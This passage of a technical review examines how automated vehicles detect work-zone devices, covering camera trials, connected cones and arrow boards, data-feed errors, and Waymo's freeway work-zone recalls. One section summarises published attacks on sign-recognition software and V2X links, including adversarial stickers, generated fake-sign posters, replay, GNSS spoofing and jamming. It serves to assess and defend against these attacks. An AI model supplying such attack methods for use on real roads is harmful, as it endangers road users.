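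The tests also used different measures of success. In Norway, success meant a signal from the car's lane departure system, and in Connecticut it meant a symbol on the dashboard. The German study measured contrast and edges but did not test whether a car would detect the line, and an earlier American project used an aftermarket camera's confidence ratings for each marking. Confidence can fall steadily as paint wears while the dashboard still shows the line as detected. This may be why camera measurements often change with line width or contrast when the cars' detection results do not.

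A short display delay can change a miss rate considerably. In the Connecticut recordings, a line sometimes reappeared on the dashboard one or two seconds after the marking had changed, though the camera might have found the line again almost at once. At 45 mph, a car travels about 100 feet in 1.5 seconds. Ten such delays on the 4.84-mile site would add nearly 4 percentage points to the miss rate, as much as one car's entire miss rate there after the repainting.

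## Field trials of tagged signs, smart cones and connected arrow boards

Trials of connected devices have mostly measured different things from tests of cameras. The early trials focused on how far away a vehicle could receive a tag's signal, with little attention to how often it failed to. The largest body of data comes from arrow boards in everyday use. It includes no automated vehicles, but it can be used to check what agencies report against what crews actually did.

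### Early tags and how far they reached

The radio-tag trials that Dehman and Farooq cite tested warnings for human drivers. Qiao, Jia and colleagues, in *Drivers’ Smart Assistance System Based on Radio Frequency Identification*, applied the idea to work zones, and a related paper by Qiao, Jia and Yu also covers stop signs and traffic signals. Drivers received the warnings 250 or 305 feet before the sign. According to Dehman and Farooq, the researchers based these distances on how far a driver needs to stop. The distances match the standard American design values for 35 and 40 mph. Because the researchers chose them to suit drivers, the equipment's maximum range may be much longer. At 55 mph the design value is 495 feet, so a highway version would need considerably more range than these trials used.

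Passive tags usually can't be read from 250 feet, so a warning at that distance needs either a battery-powered tag or a tag placed well ahead of its sign. An earlier transmitter by Garcia-Garrido and colleagues, which Dehman and Farooq also describe, sent a sign's type, position and road name to equipped vehicles up to 500 m away, giving up to 16 seconds of notice at 70 mph.

In the Minnesota study *Investigating the Effectiveness of Using Bluetooth Low-Energy Technology to Trigger In-Vehicle Messages* (Liao and Donath, 2016), an ordinary smartphone travelling at 70 mph detected a long-range Bluetooth tag on a traffic barrel on the shoulder from more than 125 m away. Dehman and Farooq give 150 m for the same system at 55 mph. Braking gently from 70 mph, at 3 m/s², takes about 96 m to slow to 45 mph and 163 m to stop, so 125 m is enough distance to slow to 45 mph but not to stop.

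The shorter distance at the higher speed suggests a delay in the phone. If the phone always takes the same time to register a tag after coming into range, the two results imply a delay of almost 4 seconds and a true range of about 240 m. Two results are too few to confirm this, but if it is right, more frequent scanning would help more than a stronger transmitter. Liao (2020) concluded that communication with the tags at highway speed was feasible and left validation in a real work zone to future research.

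Virginia Tech researchers tested ultra-widband radio, which measures distance from the travel time of very short pulses. Three fixed units located tags on workers, machines and cones to within about 10 cm, but their range was about 80 m, not the 290 m the manufacturer advertised. That is less than half the length of the 660-foot (200 m) taper described earlier. The researchers found that the radio works best indoors, where walls reflect the signal, and advised against using it in outdoor work zones.

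Only this trial tested a product against its specification in the surroundings where crews would use it, and the product failed. Dehman and Farooq's summary of the radio-tag and Bluetooth trials gives distances but no miss rates or numbers of runs. These trials showed that the idea can work, but not that it works reliably.

US DOT (2025) describes a Vermont test that came closer to a count of devices. In July 2019, researchers drove a survey vehicle with a tag reader past 32 passive tags on signs and guardrails. They wanted to help agencies keep an inventory of signs. A survey vehicle can make a second pass if its reader misses a tag, but an automated vehicle gets only one. Even if a reader detected all 32 tags the first time, the true miss rate could be as high as 9% at 95% confidence.

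### How Virginia Tech's smart cones draw a boundary

After the ultra-wideband trial, the Virginia Tech group switched to satellite positioning with RTK corrections. *Smart Work Zone System* (Talledo Vilela, Mollenhauer and colleagues, 2022) describes a box weighing less than 2 pounds that clamps onto an ordinary traffic cone. The box sends its position by radio to a base station up to 300 m away, or farther if other cones relay the message. The system is mainly meant to alert workers when they leave the safe area, but the base station also broadcasts to vehicles.

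The base station turns separate cone positions into a closed boundary. Its software calculates a center point, sorts the cones counterclockwise by their direction from that point, and joins each cone to the next. Joining them in the order their messages first arrived could make the edges cross. The software redraws the boundary whenever a cone moves more than 5 cm. Workers can therefore change the work area just by moving cones, according to VTTI's *Smart Work Zone System*, a short summary of the project.

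Sorting cones by their direction from the center point suits a compact work area. It could fail on a long one that follows a bend, because the center point may lie outside the area, with cones on the inner and outer edges in nearly the same direction. Talledo Vilela and colleagues acknowledge that two cones at the same angle can confuse the software. They expect this mainly when a stray cone is switched on nearby or an intended cone stops transmitting. If one of four cones marking the corners of a rectangle stops transmitting, the boundary becomes a triangle with half the area.

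Accuracy depended heavily on the site. Under normal conditions, the base station receives signals from eight or nine satellites, spends about 15 minutes fixing its position, and then sends corrections that give an accuracy of about 20 cm. Near buildings, accuracy averaged 30 to 40 cm. The hardest test was a live work zone on US 23 in Wise County, Virginia, among mountains and next to a concrete wall. The base station received signals from only four satellites and could not produce corrections. Its position was accurate only to about 1.5 m, and workers got false alerts.

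These differences matter for lane closures. If the figures are standard deviations, a cone 0.3 m inside a lane line would appear outside its lane about 7% of the time at 20 cm and 20% at 35 cm, compared with the 43% calculated earlier for 1.5 m. None of these figures reaches the centimeter-level accuracy that VTTI reports, and the errors at all these sites exceeded the 5 cm threshold for redrawing the boundary. If a cone's calculated position shifts by more than that threshold, the software could redraw the boundary even though nobody has moved the cone.

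The Wise County test and a later parking-lot demonstration each used four smart cones. The published dataset contains 1,455,451 data points, but they come from only three locations and concern alerts to workers. Nobody measured how often an approaching automated vehicle received the boundary and placed it in the correct lane.

### Half a million arrow-board activations

Connected arrow boards have a much longer record. *Guidance for Incorporating Work Zone Data within Traffic Management Operations* (Knickerbocker, Ravichandra-Mouli and Bogati, 2024) covers 498,358 activations collected in 18 states between January 2023 and August 2024. The researchers, at Iowa State University, downloaded each board's status every minute and counted each unbroken period with the same arrow pattern as one activation, so a single job can produce several, for example when a crew changes a left arrow to a right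 one. The Iowa data came from several manufacturers, but the data for the other 17 states came from only one.

The researchers first had to identify the road each board was on, so they searched for roads within a set distance of the board's reported position. The table below shows the results, with the last two columns calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Search radius | One road | Several roads | No road | One road, as share of boards with any road | One road, as share of all |
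|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 57,070 | 441,288 | 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 250 ft | 82,682 | 362,998 | 52,678 | 19% | 17% |
| 150 ft | 114,110 | 289,088 | 95,160 | 28% | 23% |
| 50 ft | 203,886 | 96,534 | 197,938 | 68% | 41% |
| 25 ft | 178,118 | 27,660 | 292,580 | 87% | 36% |

Only 36% of all activations matched a single road within 25 feet. The abstract highlights a figure of 86.6% for that radius, which excludes the 292,580 activations, well over half of the total, with no road inside it. The best result for all activations at any radius was 41%, at 50 feet. A wider search finds a road for more boards, but it also picks up cross streets, frontage roads and the opposite side of the highway.

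A board's reported position may be correct even when no mapped road is nearby, because maps often store a road as a line along its middle, and a board on the shoulder of a wide road can be more than 25 feet from that line. The nearest mapped road was within 50 feet for 73.3% of activations on Interstates but only 34.2% on county roads.

For Iowa, the researchers also used a more careful method. They assigned each board to the nearest road within 150 feet, then searched for reported work zones only along that road, up to half a mile beyond each end of the work zone. This avoids matching a board to work on a different road, unless the nearest road is the wrong one, as it may be on a frontage road close to a highway.

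### What the boards reveal about agency feeds

Knickerbocker and colleagues then compared the boards with the work zones that three states published in WZDx feeds. Boards near a reported work zone accounted for 31.1% of the time boards were active in Iowa, 11.3% in Wisconsin and 1.2% in Colorado. These are shares of active minutes, although they appear in the abstract as shares of activations. The Wisconsin and Colorado figures are less certain because they are based on only 36 and 66 activations near a work zone.

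These percentages make the feeds look worse than they are, because the Iowa feed covers work that the state transportation department reports, while contractors also use their boards on city and county roads. On state roads, 60.1% of activations were near a reported work zone. Some of the other activations probably came from boards that were in the wrong place or left on by mistake, but many may have marked real closures that nobody had entered in the feed. A vehicle that relied on the feed would have no warning of those closures.

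When a board matched a report, the reported start was usually too early. The feed labels a work zone "verified" once an operator has linked a board to it. At verified work zones in Iowa, boards came on an average of 290 minutes after the reported start time and 0.99 miles past the reported starting point. At work zones without that label, the averages were 139 minutes and 0.51 miles. The analysis and its charts show this order, but the abstract states that the boards came on before the reported time and place.

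At the earlier rate of 1,200 vehicles an hour, 5,800 vehicles would pass in 290 minutes, and any that relied on the feed would expect a closure that had not yet begun. But the average may exaggerate the usual delay. The researchers compared only boards and work zones that started within a day of each other, 12% of the possible pairs. They also seem to have counted each activation separately, so a board that a crew switched off for lunch and on again would count as a late start.

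Verified work zones had the larger errors, probably because operators link boards mainly to long jobs, whose reported limits often cover more road than a crew uses in one day. The location error does not seem unique to this study, since an earlier study of 18 Iowa work zones, which Dehman and Farooq cite, found an average difference of 0.96 miles.

On one night in Colorado, the feed listed a work zone planned for 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., but the arrow boards indicated a lane closure only from 2:17 to 2:36 a.m. and from 3:50 to 4:09 a.m., a total of 38 minutes. These closures were 0.8 and 2.4 miles past the reported start of the work zone.

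### Rules for linking a board to a work zone

Boards can correct these errors only if a person or software links them to the right entry in the feed. In Iowa, operators do this by hand. The state expected contractors to supply each board's identity number, but Knickerbocker and colleagues report that they do not. Early in 2024, Iowa began alerting operators to active boards. The number of verified work zones then rose sharply, but their share of all work zones peaked at 1.7% that May, counting each night and direction of work separately. Operators often skipped short jobs because linking and unlinking the boards took too long.

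The share will never reach 100%, since many work zones do not close a lane or need an arrow board. But it could have been much higher. In Iowa, boards near unverified work zones were active for more than three times as many hours as those near verified ones. The Wisconsin and Colorado feeds contained no verified work zones during the study, although both states were developing automatic matching.

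The matching rules trade off misses against false detections. Iowa lets a board activate a planned work zone no more than 60 minutes before the planned start, which prevents a board switched on by mistake from creating a closure in the middle of the day. But when the researchers interviewed the state's staff, the system also ended a work zone at its planned time even if the board was still on, so if a crew ran late, the feed would stop reporting a lane that was still closed. The state was developing a notification that would let staff extend the end time.

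Minnesota planned a more inclusive rule. Its software would link a board to any work zone within 500 m and create a new entry if it found none. This should catch unreported maintenance work but also create more false entries from boards that crews forget to switch off. Wisconsin's staff were considering what to do when a board goes offline. If the software removes the work zone at once, a brief loss of signal will delete one that is still active, but if it waits an hour, vehicles may get warnings about a closure that ended 50 minutes ago.

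Another problem is that an arrow board's position does not show which side of a divided highway it serves. Iowa's software allowed only one board per work zone, even when crews had closed lanes in both directions. Wisconsin hoped to solve this with separate markers at the start and end of each closure, since their order shows the direction of travel. One manufacturer colors the two markers differently so that crews do not swap them.

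### The CARMA trial

The Federal Highway Administration has tested the later part of the process, in which a vehicle receives a work zone message and acts on it. In a test under CARMA, its research program on automated vehicles that cooperate by radio, an automated car approached a closed lane on a two-lane road. A temporary traffic signal let each direction use the open lane in turn. Software took the closure data from a work zone data exchange and sent it to the car through a roadside unit. The signal also sent its current phase and timing by radio. The car updated its internal map and planned a path through the open lane.

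Evaluators from the Volpe Center, a federal transportation research institute, checked whether the car obeyed the signal, followed the new lane layout and slowed from 20 to 15 mph in the work zone. The agency reports that the systems communicated correctly in every test run and that the car responded appropriately. This is the most direct evidence that an automated vehicle can use a message to drive through a lane closure.

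However, the agency's summary does not give the number of runs, so the result does not show how low the failure rate is. At 20 mph, the car also had far more time to react than it would on a highway. Most importantly, the researchers had entered the description of the closure themselves. The trial tested whether a car could use a correct description, but the arrow-board data suggest that obtaining one is often harder. The agency lists tests with cellular networks and C-V2X as possible future research.

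### Batteries, collisions and cost

Arrow boards are the easiest devices to keep powered because they already have a supply for their lamps. A smart cone needs its own battery. Talledo Vilela and colleagues give a battery life of 20 hours, which is enough for a shift but not for a closure lasting several days, when the crew would have to collect, charge and replace the units.

The risk of a failure grows with the number of cones. If each unit has a 99% chance of working throughout a shift, all 13 in the highway taper will work in about 88% of shifts. At 97% per unit, the figure falls to 67%. Marking only the two ends of the work zone is more dependable, because both units will work in 94% of shifts even at the lower rate, but the vehicle would then have to find the exact line of the taper with its own sensors.

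The smart cone software redraws the boundary whenever a cone moves more than 5 cm, so a car that knocks a cone into the work area would shift the boundary too. As described, the software does not distinguish this from a worker moving the cone on purpose. An accelerometer could help. Knickerbocker and colleagues describe a low-cost design by Vorhes and Noyce that sends an alert when a device accelerates suddenly, as in a collision.

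The added electronics can also become a hazard. In low-speed crash tests of the Virginia Tech cone, the electronics box stayed attached when the vehicle hit the cone but came off when the cone hit the ground. The designers were concerned that a faster car could throw the box at a worker, so they added a steel cable to hold it to the cone. The project did not have money for the full crash tests in the American standard for roadside hardware, but the team believes the new design would pass them.

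The cost of equipping a work zone with smart cones is still unclear. Safe-D's *UTC Project Information Form* (2021) gives a budget of $300,000 for developing the whole Virginia Tech system, half from a federal program and half from Virginia's transportation agencies. That budget is for research, so it can't be used to estimate the price of a cone. Connected arrow boards are probably easier to justify because a closure needs far fewer boards than cones. Knickerbocker and colleagues also note that contractors can add a kit to boards they already own.

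Staff time and approvals add to the cost. The National Academies' *Modern Solutions to Safe and Efficient Work Zone Travel* (2025) describes a later version of the Virginia Tech system, whose worker devices last a full day shift and charge overnight. The researchers planned to try it in live work zones in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Iowa in late 2023, but delays in buying equipment and getting permission to share data pushed the trials back to spring 2024. Because the road projects were already under contract, the states could not require contractors to take part and had to look for volunteers.

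Devices that need no extra action from workers seem most likely to stay in use. Knickerbocker and colleagues summarize a trial of about three years in western New York, where the most successful devices were kits that reported automatically when a crew switched on an arrow board or a truck's hazard lights. Beacons that workers had to activate were less successful. But the automatic kits also report when someone switches on the lights for another reason.

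### Does communication eliminate false detection?

Dehman and Farooq are right about one kind of false detection, in which a camera mistakes a 30 for an 80 or a billboard for a road sign. A digital message contains the number itself, and error checks reject almost every message that noise has corrupted. If the right tag is on the right sign and the sign is in force, the vehicle should not get the wrong limit.

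Connected devices can still produce false detections when the device or its record is wrong. Knickerbocker and colleagues warn that their activation data include boards that crews left on beside the road or in storage areas. Knowing whether a board's panel was raised for use would identify many of these cases, but too few boards reported this for the researchers to filter the data. Iowa has set up alerts for boards that are active outside their assigned work zones and for work zones that the system has verified incorrectly.

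The false alerts in Wise County had another cause. The devices were in use and their messages arrived, but the positions they reported were wrong. A camera would have avoided this error because it locates a cone relative to the vehicle, without satellites. Replacing cameras with messages would therefore exchange some false detections for others, and it is not yet possible to tell which are more common.

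The New York trial came closest to checking reports against what drivers saw. It sent more than 7,626 reports to navigation companies, which led to an estimated 165,000 alerts and 5,500 positive responses from Waze users. The responses suggest that many reports were correct, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because most alerts drew no positive response and drivers who see no roadwork may not answer.

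Camera researchers have at least published counts of the devices their software found and missed. Knickerbocker and colleagues cite a test by Seo and colleagues in which software found 90% of 205 temporary devices in 94 images, but only 86% of the cones and half of the barricades, with many false detections. These are poor results from a small sample. To show that communication does better, trials of connected devices need to report how many devices were in place, how many a passing vehicle received messages from and assigned to the correct lane, and how many it reported where there were none.

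## Experiments that attack each channel

Attack experiments test whether a person can deliberately cause missed or false detections. An attacker can hide a sign from a camera by altering the sign's surface, but has to block a connected device's messages to hide it from a receiver. To make a false device appear, the attacker has to show the camera a misleading image or send the receiver a false message.

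### How an altered sign misleads the software

A recognition network calculates a score for each kind of sign from the values of many pixels. Researchers can work out which pixel changes would most lower the stop-sign score, and print a pattern that produces roughly those changes. Each change can be small because the effects add up. Suppose a sign covers 20 by 20 pixels and, in a simplified network, each altered pixel lowers the score by 0.002. Altering all 400 would lower the score by 0.8, for example from 0.95 to 0.15, which is below most detection thresholds.

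In a hiding attack, stickers on a genuine sign make the software miss it, although people can still read it. In an appearing attack, the software reports a sign where people see only a poster or a logo. This is possible because people and software rely on different features. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated images that resembled stop signs but lacked the lettering (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). People recognized 19% of them as stop signs, while the software recognized 82%.

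Because an attacker rarely has access to the software in a production car, researchers usually design a pattern using a publicly available network and test whether it also works on the car.

### Hiding signs from four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published methods and made two versions of each, using different public networks. One car recognized only stop signs, two only speed limit signs and one both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. They tested all six versions on each pair, with three runs for each of the 30 combinations.

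The attack had no effect in any run for 28 of the combinations. For the other two, it hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. No pattern hid the speed limit sign from that car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for networks other than the one used to design the attack.

Part of this difference arises because earlier researchers generally averaged success over video frames, while Wang and colleagues scored whole approaches to a sign. The overall average also understates the risk to the vulnerable car, because two of the six patterns hid the stop sign from it every time, and an attacker who had tested that model would use one of them.

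Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success in any one combination. A pattern that works on 63% of approaches would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. The failures across 28 combinations are much better evidence that these older methods rarely work on production cars.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They seem too confident in this figure, which is the combined share of five brands, including one they did not test but listed to keep the others anonymous. They also assume that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

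### Why sign memory makes hiding harder

The researchers also found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it. They showed each stationary car a genuine sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. Ordinary tracking between frames typically keeps a detection for no more than three seconds.

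To hide a sign from a car with this memory, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the software could detect the sign. A false sign has to succeed only once. If there are *m* detection moments, and the attack has an independent chance *p* of succeeding at each, then

- chance that the real sign stays hidden = *p*^*m*
- chance that the false sign appears = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

With five detection moments, the difference is very large.

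| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | More than 99.9% |

Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to the older methods. One method hid a stop sign in 89% of frames within 5 m, but in only 3% of frames between 15 and 20 m, where the software could detect the sign and store it. Its average success rate was 47.5% per frame, but its estimated success rate per approach was only 5.2%. Another method had one version that hid signs and one that made signs appear. Their estimated success rates were 12.4% and 64.2%, respectively, on networks not used to design them.

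The real gap may be smaller, because the detection moments are not independent. The pattern, camera and software stay the same throughout an approach, so an attack that works at one distance may well work at the next. If every moment had the same outcome, both chances would equal *p*. The all-or-nothing results on the four cars suggest that outcomes are strongly linked.

Memory also can't explain all 28 failures, because the one car without it resisted all six patterns. The car that two patterns misled had memory.

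The test speed may have made hiding the sign harder than it would be on a road. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 m from the sign. Covering that distance takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but only 3.2 seconds at 35 mph. If the software has one independent chance per second to detect the sign, and the attack has a 90% probability of blocking each one, the sign would stay hidden for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 73% at 35 mph. The team also tested only on sunny afternoons.

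### Making false signs appear to two production cars

Ma and colleagues reported a 97% success rate in making two production cars detect false signs. They used an image generator to produce patterns resembling graffiti or logos and printed them as posters 60 cm square. Each car drove past ten times in each scenario, with the poster either directly ahead or to the side. An observer in the back seat recorded whether the car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning. Between runs, the team moved the car away to clear its memory.

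The difference in goals probably explains much of the gap between 97% and 6.67%. A false sign only has to be detected once, whereas stickers on a real sign have to prevent every detection. Ma and colleagues could also design a whole poster, and their figure comes from a single new method, while the lower figure is an average of three older ones.

The new method also seems to matter. In a digital test on eight recognition networks, its false stop signs succeeded in 82.7% of cases on average, compared with 15% to 17% for two earlier attacks of the same type. The cars and signs also differed between the two studies, so each factor's contribution cannot be calculated.

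A car that displays a false sign may not brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, where their false stop sign made an automated car stop in all ten runs. Earlier methods never made the car stop, because the software recognized the false sign too late to affect the car's decision.

An attacker can also use an ordinary copy of a sign. In the control runs by Wang and colleagues, the cars recognized every unaltered sign on the roof, even though no map would list one there. A copied sign on a public road would probably mislead many cameras, but it would also mislead drivers, so a complaint would be more likely. The generated posters are less obvious to people but still look odd. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the images for a real stop sign, and 41% thought them likely to appear in daily life.

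Filtering out suspicious patterns can do more harm than the attack. One defense that Ma and colleagues tested reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the software then detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

### What a digital signature proves

A V2X unit signs each message with a private key. The receiver uses the matching public key, supplied in the sender's certificate, to check that nobody has changed the message, and also checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate. Van der Ploeg, van de Sluis and colleagues (2023) explain in *SECREDAS* that certificates also limit what each unit may send. For example, a roadside unit can have permission to announce speed limits, and receivers can reject speed limits from units without it.

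A signature makes it hard for an outsider with a radio to fake a lane closure, but it does not prevent an authorized unit from sending false information. An attacker who controls a vehicle's internal network can change the speed or position data before it reaches the V2X unit, which then signs the false values, so the attacker does not need to extract the private key.

The signature identifies a certificate, not necessarily a person. According to Rochester Institute of Technology's *Introduction to Connected Vehicle Security* (2026), vehicles change their certificates about every five minutes to make tracking harder. Only authorized bodies can link these certificates to a particular vehicle. An attacker who has several valid certificates at once can make one unit pose as several vehicles.

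In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine message and resends it at another time or place. The signature remains valid because the content has not changed, so receivers also check the time. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) describes a rule for rejecting messages with a timestamp that is in the future or older than the validity period. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) adds that geographic limits and expiry times help identify replayed hazard warnings, and that receivers can also detect exact duplicates. A replay within the validity period is harder to recognize.

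### How receivers check whether a message is plausible

Receivers also need plausibility checks, which judge how likely a message's content is to be true. Rochester Institute of Technology gives the example of a vehicle that claims to have traveled 300 miles in ten seconds. *VeReMi* (2018) compares four simple checks on messages that vehicles send about themselves. They test whether the sender is within the expected radio range, whether it has appeared suddenly, whether its reported speed is consistent with its positions, and whether it has moved a minimum distance.

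One failed check may come from a faulty sensor, so *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) recommends looking for repeated failures before concluding that a sender is misbehaving. The authorities can then revoke the sender's certificates. Revoking them is a large administrative task because each vehicle needs about 1,040 certificates a year, or around 309 billion for all registered vehicles in the United States.

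At an intersection in Helmond, the Netherlands, van der Ploeg and colleagues demonstrated checks for false messages about objects, vehicles and traffic lights. In one scenario, the traffic light system broadcast green for every direction. Software detected that conflicting directions had green lights at the same time, and the roadside unit warned nearby vehicles. IRT SystemX's announcement *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) describes similar checks on a moving car but does not include detection rates.

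These checks seem less useful for work zones than for vehicles. A cone has no speed to compare with its position, and a real closure can appear within minutes. A 5 mph limit on an open freeway would look suspicious, but a false closure with a normal taper and a 45 mph limit would not. The receiver would need other evidence to reject it, such as an agency record or images from the vehicle's own camera.

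### Tests of false messages and false positions

In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) simulated 76 kinds of attack, including false speeds, replayed messages and nonexistent vehicles. Of the 1,870 vehicles in the simulation, 374 were attackers and 150 others could react to the messages they received. The attacks fell into nine groups, and every group caused some vehicles to change speed. In one case, a stationary car reported that it was traveling at 46 m/s, and the car behind accelerated and hit it at 6.6 m/s.

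Attacks on speed data raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105. The other groups of attacks changed the total by between −6 and +10. If collisions were independent, a total of 66 would typically vary by about 8 by chance, so only the increase to 105 is clearly larger than chance variation. Even with the speed-data attacks, only 17 collisions involved a vehicle following a command based on an attacked message.

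The simulation is better evidence about how false information spreads than about crash risk. In another sequence, a false message made one car move, and that car's truthful report of its movement made a second car move. But the researchers had switched off message security, and while the V2X commands were active, they also switched off a safety check that keeps simulated cars from following too closely. The messages described vehicles and emergency braking, not signs or work zones.

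False satellite signals can make an uncompromised V2X unit send false information. Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, tested this on commercial onboard and roadside units with inexpensive radio equipment. The onboard unit accepted and transmitted false positions and speeds of up to 200 km/h, and the system did not detect the attack. Signing the messages would not have helped, because the unit itself was reporting what its satellite receiver had calculated.

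The false data included accelerations of nearly 20 m/s², about twice that of gravity, so a simple plausibility check could have caught them. A smaller, gradual error might pass such a check and still place a car or a smart cone in the wrong lane.

### Jamming and overloaded receivers

Jamming means transmitting interference that stops a receiver from picking up genuine signals. It can hide every connected device in an area at once, without forged messages. BME Traffic Lab's *Mixed-reality V2X testing with SDR interference* (2025) describes a test on a Hungarian motorway in which generated interference caused vehicles with real V2X units to lose 29.69% of packets and, at times, all communication.

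Repeated messages can make up for most random losses at that rate, but not for a complete loss of communication.

Jamming can also affect satellite positioning. IABG (2025), a German testing company, reports from authorized outdoor tests that even low-power interference can significantly degrade it. Smart cones could then lose the accuracy they need to mark a lane, even if their V2X link still works.

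An attacker can also overload a receiver with more data than it can process. Tine, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of Protocol-Compliant Denial-of-Service Attacks*, tested this with two cars on a closed track. Without the attack, the receiver got 99.2% of safety messages, with an average delay of 35 milliseconds. Under the heaviest attack, it got 10.2%, the delay rose to 420 milliseconds, and the collision warning never appeared.

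According to the abstract, the attack messages traveled over the direct C-V2X radio link, but the description of the test setup shows that they arrived through an ordinary network connection. The bottleneck was the receiver's processor. Tine and colleagues recommend reserving processing time for safety messages and limiting how much data each sender can deliver. These measures could prevent this failure without changing the radio standard, though they would not stop radio jamming.

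Lost messages matter more when a vehicle depends more on them. In *A Security Benchmarking Approach for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Applications*, Malik (2025) simulated jamming of vehicles that follow one another in a coordinated group. The controller that relied mainly on messages between vehicles was the most vulnerable.

### Reach, cost and traceability

The table below compares the attacks. The row on data feeds is an inference from how such feeds work, not an experimental result.

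| Attack | Vehicles within reach | What the attacker needs | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or false sign | Those passing the sign with vulnerable software | Printing and a visit to the site | The sign or poster |
| False message with a valid signature | Equipped vehicles within radio range | Control of an authorized unit | A certificate that authorities can trace |
| Jamming or false satellite signals | All suitable receivers within range | A radio transmitter | Little, unless someone records the signal |
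| False entry in a data feed | All vehicles that use the feed | Access to an agency's or supplier's system | Login and server records |

Attacks on communication generally have a wider reach than attacks on cameras or LiDAR. A false entry in a data feed could affect vehicles across a state, whatever cameras they have, while a sticker affects one sign and may work on only one car model. A false message from a roadside unit, like a false sign, affects traffic at only one place.

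Signatures make false messages harder to send and easier to trace than false signs. But the certificate may lead investigators to a vehicle that someone else took control of, in which case the owner is also a victim and they still have to identify the attacker. Jamming requires no certificate, so message security does not help to identify the person responsible. Protection is also incomplete for satellite positioning. Europe's Galileo system offers a way to authenticate its signals, but Jiménez and colleagues report that its use in V2X is still at a very early stage.

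### Why success rates do not show how often attacks happen

An experiment measures the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. The risk on the road also depends on how many people attack, where they do it and how long each attack lasts. If attackers altered one stop sign in 100,000 and always succeeded, they would add only 0.001 percentage points to the average miss rate. But they could choose a dangerous intersection, so the average would be a poor measure of the harm.

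None of these experiments measured how often attacks happen on public roads. Gaber and colleagues made 20% of their simulated vehicles attackers, but that figure was a simulation setting, not an estimate of how many real drivers would send false messages. Crash and complaint records may not show the true number of attacks either, because a driver who sees a wrong speed limit will probably blame the camera, and an attacker may have removed the poster before anyone investigates.

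## Vehicles on public roads: recalls, incidents and speed limit tests

Automated vehicles also miss or misread traffic control devices when nobody is attacking them. The evidence from public roads comes mainly from recall reports, accounts of single incidents, and tests in which a team drives a car over a long route and checks the speed limits it displays. Unlike most of the trials described so far, the recalls and incidents involve driverless cars in ordinary traffic, but their records rarely show how many devices the same cars handled correctly.

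### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles because some of them had driven into freeway work zones. The recall covered the cars that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo described the events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers have to file with NHTSA, the regulator.

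Six of the events happened in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. The cars did not recognize signs closing a freeway ramp, drove past them and entered planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars recognize and respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones separating their lane from a closed one and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on June 8 to conduct a recall.

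Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that no collisions or injuries resulted. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that a rider expected to die and that Waymo offered three free rides.

Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognize the work zone. The "and/or" leaves unclear how many of the seven cars had recognized the work zone before they drove into it. The form's separate field for the cause of the defect is blank.

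Where cars failed to recognize a closure, the events are consistent with the problem described earlier, in which software treats a row of cones as separate obstacles and finds a path between two of them. A car that recognized the closure and entered anyway had a planning fault that better sensors would not have fixed. Another Waymo recall, from May 2026, also involved an inadequate response to a hazard the car could detect. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross.

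### Which of the faults a message could cure

A message about the closure could help a car that has failed to recognize a work zone, but it would help much less if the car had recognized the work zone and given it too little weight.

Suppose a simplified planner gives each possible path a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest. Staying in the open lane, close to some other hazard, has a penalty of 60. Entering a closed lane has a penalty of 100 multiplied by the probability that the lane is closed. If the cameras and LiDAR put that probability at 40%, the penalty for entering is 40 and the car drives between the cones. If a message raises the probability to 95%, the penalty rises to 95 and the car stays in the open lane.

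Now suppose the developers had set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 50. Even if the closure is certain, this is lower than the penalty for staying near the hazard, so the car enters the lane with or without a message. To fix this, the developers have to change the penalties. Waymo's planner is certainly more complicated, but any planner that weighs a closure against other dangers can have both problems.

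An early message might still help, because a car that receives a warning 500 m before the closure can slow down or leave more room before it has to choose between a hazard and a row of cones. This would make the conflict rarer but would not eliminate it.

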